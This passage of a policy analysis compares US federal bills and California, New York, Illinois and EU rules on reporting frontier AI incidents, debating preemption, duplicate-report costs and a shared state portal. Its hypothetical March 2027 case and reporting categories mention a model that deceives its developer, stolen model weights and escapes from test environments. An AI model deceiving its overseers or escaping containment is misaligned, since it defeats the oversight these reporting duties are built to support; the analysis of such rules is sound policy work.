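| Great American AI Act, June | Interference with weights, failed risk mitigation or loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Three-year bar on laws specific to model development |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June | Listed behavior, weight thefts, capabilities and near misses | 7 days, or less if danger is imminent | No override, but limits on using federal reports |
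| FRONTIER Act, July | The states' four categories, with fewer injury conditions | 72 hours | Bar on "new" duties |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | None given by Hashim and colleagues | None given by Hashim and colleagues | Stronger state laws survive |

A federal regulator could test and approve models without any deadline for reporting later incidents, leaving the state deadlines as the only ones in the United States. If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps July's 72-hour deadline, developers would have to report many incidents to a fourth American recipient.

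The SAFE AI Act's delayed start is also a problem. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, when developers would already have been reporting to New York and Illinois for 20 months.

### The new Congress and the president's signature

All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

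The change of control makes a bill that simply cancels state laws much less likely. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has already published principles for federal AI rules that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, "Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework", 2026). According to Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026), strong legislation has become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature.

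The need for Trump's signature could bring preemption back. Trump wants to override state AI laws, and Democrats want binding duties on developers, so each side has something to trade. The Senate has already discussed such a bargain. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with preemption of state AI laws.

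Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before January. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, named a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as one possibility, though it was then far from a deal. With less than a month left, Republicans look unlikely to pass a bill in time.

### What three federal designs would do to state deadlines

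A federal law could set minimum reporting duties that states could add to, or it could replace the state duties with a federal one. It could also bar state duties without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

| Federal design | State deadlines | Substitution clauses | Who gets the first reports in the March 2027 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with a reporting duty | Continue | Can operate | Commerce, California, New York, two Illinois offices and the EU |
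| Ceiling with a reporting duty | End | Have no purpose | Commerce and the EU |
| Bar with no federal duty | End | Have no purpose | The EU |

If the federal rule were a floor, companies would at first have more to file. They would file less only if states designated the federal rule as a substitute for their own. If all three states did so and a company opted in in each, it would send its first reports to the Commerce Department and the EU, with a copy to New York.

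The July FRONTIER Act shows how close a federal bill could get to that result. Its 72-hour deadline and broad categories should satisfy California. New York would need to check when the 72 hours began. Illinois would look for audits of risk assessments and incident reporting. The bill requires large developers to have their safety frameworks audited every year, including how they respond to incidents. That might be enough, but the Illinois agency would have to decide.

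A clause that protected only "stronger" state laws could be hard to apply, because a state law can be stronger in some ways and weaker in others. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than a federal 72-hour deadline, for example, but its deception category might be stronger than anything in the federal law. If Congress wants a floor, it would be clearer to preserve every state duty that a company can meet while also obeying the federal law. State reporting duties would pass that test, since a company can easily file two reports.

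**Under a ceiling,** the federal deadline could be earlier than any of the deadlines it replaced. In the March 2027 example, the missing weights don't trigger any state deadline, but they would be reportable under the July FRONTIER Act. If the Act's 72-hour period began with the alert at 09:00 on Monday, March 1, the federal report would be due at 09:00 on Thursday, March 4. That is 32 hours before the company's first report to Illinois under current law.

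The federal duty would have to begin when the state duties end. If the state duties ended when the president signed the law and the federal duty began six months later, no American authority would be entitled to a report during those six months. A bill could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal reporting office opened.

If Congress barred state reporting rules without creating a federal duty, the company's only deadline on these facts would be the EU's, on Saturday, March 6. It would have no duty under AI law to warn American police about the plant in Ohio. If the model had deceived its developer without taking any weights or causing any harm, the company would not have to report the deception to anyone.

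### What duplicate reports cost

The July FRONTIER Act's sponsors argued for uniform rules in place of a patchwork of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The March 2027 example gives that argument some support. The company makes about ten submissions in 13 days, and the governments end up with different accounts unless it keeps amending them. The engineers who know what happened are also searching for the missing copy of the model, so regulators' calls take time away from the search.

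Cybersecurity is the best comparison because companies have dealt with overlapping deadlines for reporting cyber incidents for years. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber incident reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies. It recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms, and suggested that the government consider a single portal.

The federal cyber rules are good evidence that overlapping rules are a nuisance, but they are only partly comparable to the AI rules. They came from agencies with different purposes and often used different definitions, whereas California, New York and Illinois define incidents in the same words and ask for nearly the same facts. The comparison better fits the differences between the states and the EU, but no American bill can remove the EU's report, which is the longest of the four.

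The study also complicates the case for preemption, since all 45 requirements were federal. Ending the state duties would not stop the federal government from creating several of its own. An AI developer might still have to report the same theft of model weights to the Commerce Department under an AI law and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, under CIRCIA.

A rough calculation suggests that the direct cost of filing extra state reports is small. When CISA proposed its CIRCIA rule in 2024, it estimated that industry would spend about $1.4 billion over 11 years and file about 210,000 reports. That is under $7,000 per report, even though the total includes other costs such as reading the rule and preserving data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If each lab had ten reportable incidents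 a year and filed four extra state reports on each incident, the extra reports would cost about $1.4 million a year in total at that rate.

Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be minor for companies of this size. Taking up a few key engineers' time during an emergency is a more serious problem, which these figures don't include. But the state forms require four basic facts, so a lawyer could complete one after a short conversation.

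Developers have generally asked for federal rules but have not agreed on what those rules should be. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill to lawmakers. Its spokesperson told AFP that the bill would require testing, public transparency, independent evaluation and a strong security program (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). That list does not include incident reports. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could prevent stronger regulation later.

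OpenAI asked California in 2025 to accept federal or European commitments in place of state rules, but it has since called for tougher rules in California. Both companies seem more concerned with who sets the safety rules and how strict they are than with the burden of filing reports.

### The case for keeping the state rules

The simplest argument for keeping the state duties is that no federal duty exists to replace them. Congress has debated preempting state AI laws since 2025 but has not enacted a deadline for reporting AI incidents. If the state duties ended first, governments would lose reports they are about to receive, and Congress might not require others later.

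The states have also avoided most of the conflict expected from a patchwork of laws. Davis Wright Tremaine called the three laws a de facto national standard, and John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups them as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks among state and international rules.

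That consensus weakens the case for preemption, but it could break down. New York's office can add reporting requirements, and California's governor wants a broader reporting duty. If ten more states copied the law and each changed a definition, the cost estimate above would be much too low. Congress would then have a better reason to step in than it has now.

Having more than one recipient provides a backup if an agency ignores a report or loses its funding. The Canary essay cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the federal government created in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks. A departmental memo dissolved the board in January 2025, during its investigation into the hacking of telecom companies. An office created by statute would be harder to abolish, but the July FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary appoint the official in charge and provided no budget.

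A backup recipient doesn't need its own deadline, though. The July bill would have let state attorneys general receive federal reports and enforce the requirement to file them, so several governments could have acted on one filing. This answers much of the worry about relying on the federal government, but Congress or a federal regulator could later narrow what companies must report, and states would have no reporting requirements of their own to fall back on.

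The evidence supports a federal reporting duty more strongly than it supports preempting state duties. A federal rule could cover thefts of model weights and escapes from test environments in every state without canceling the state duties, and canceling them would save only a modest amount of paperwork.

### A shared form or portal without preemption

States could remove most of the duplicate work without a federal law. All three acts leave it to state agencies to decide how to receive reports, so Cal OES, New York's DFS office and the two Illinois offices could probably agree to accept the same form through the same website. Each state would still receive its own legal report and could still sue if it arrived late. This differs from substitution because no state would accept compliance with another government's law in place of its own.

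In the March 2027 example, a shared portal would cut the company's ten submissions to about five:

| Date | Current law | With a shared state portal |
|---|---|---|
| March 5 | New York and two Illinois offices | One report to all three states |
| March 6 | EU | EU |
| March 9 | Warning to police or the FBI | Warning to police or the FBI |
| March 11 | New York and two Illinois offices | One report to all three states |
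| March 16 | EU | EU |
| March 17 | California | Already filed |

The July FRONTIER Act would have required about four reports in this example, plus any emergency warning. Preemption would therefore reduce this company's reporting almost no further than the portal does.

The portal would do even more to prevent contradictions. When the company learned that the weights had first left on February 24, it could correct one record and every state would see the change at once. Under current law it has to amend each report separately.

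The form would have to allow for the states' deadlines starting at different points. It could have fields for when staff first had facts suggesting an incident, when the company decided one had occurred, and when it discovered any injury. Companies would then file by the earliest deadline. California would usually get its report sooner than the law requires, but with less detail, so the portal should make later updates easy.

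Confidentiality is harder because the state public-records exemptions might not protect a copy held by a contractor or a federal agency. In the safest design, the portal would pass each report to the states and keep no copy. This would also make it less attractive to hackers, who would otherwise find descriptions of every developer's security failures in one place.

Congress could pay for a portal and let Commerce receive reports through it. Possible models are the EU's proposed portal for cyber incidents and the financial regulators' platform that Narayan suggested. The July FRONTIER Act allowed Commerce to write rules for sending reports securely to state attorneys general, and a later bill could keep that system but drop the limits on state law.

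Without waiting for that, New York and Illinois could copy the fields in California's existing form and add the times that their own deadlines depend on. A company could then reuse one document even before the websites are connected.
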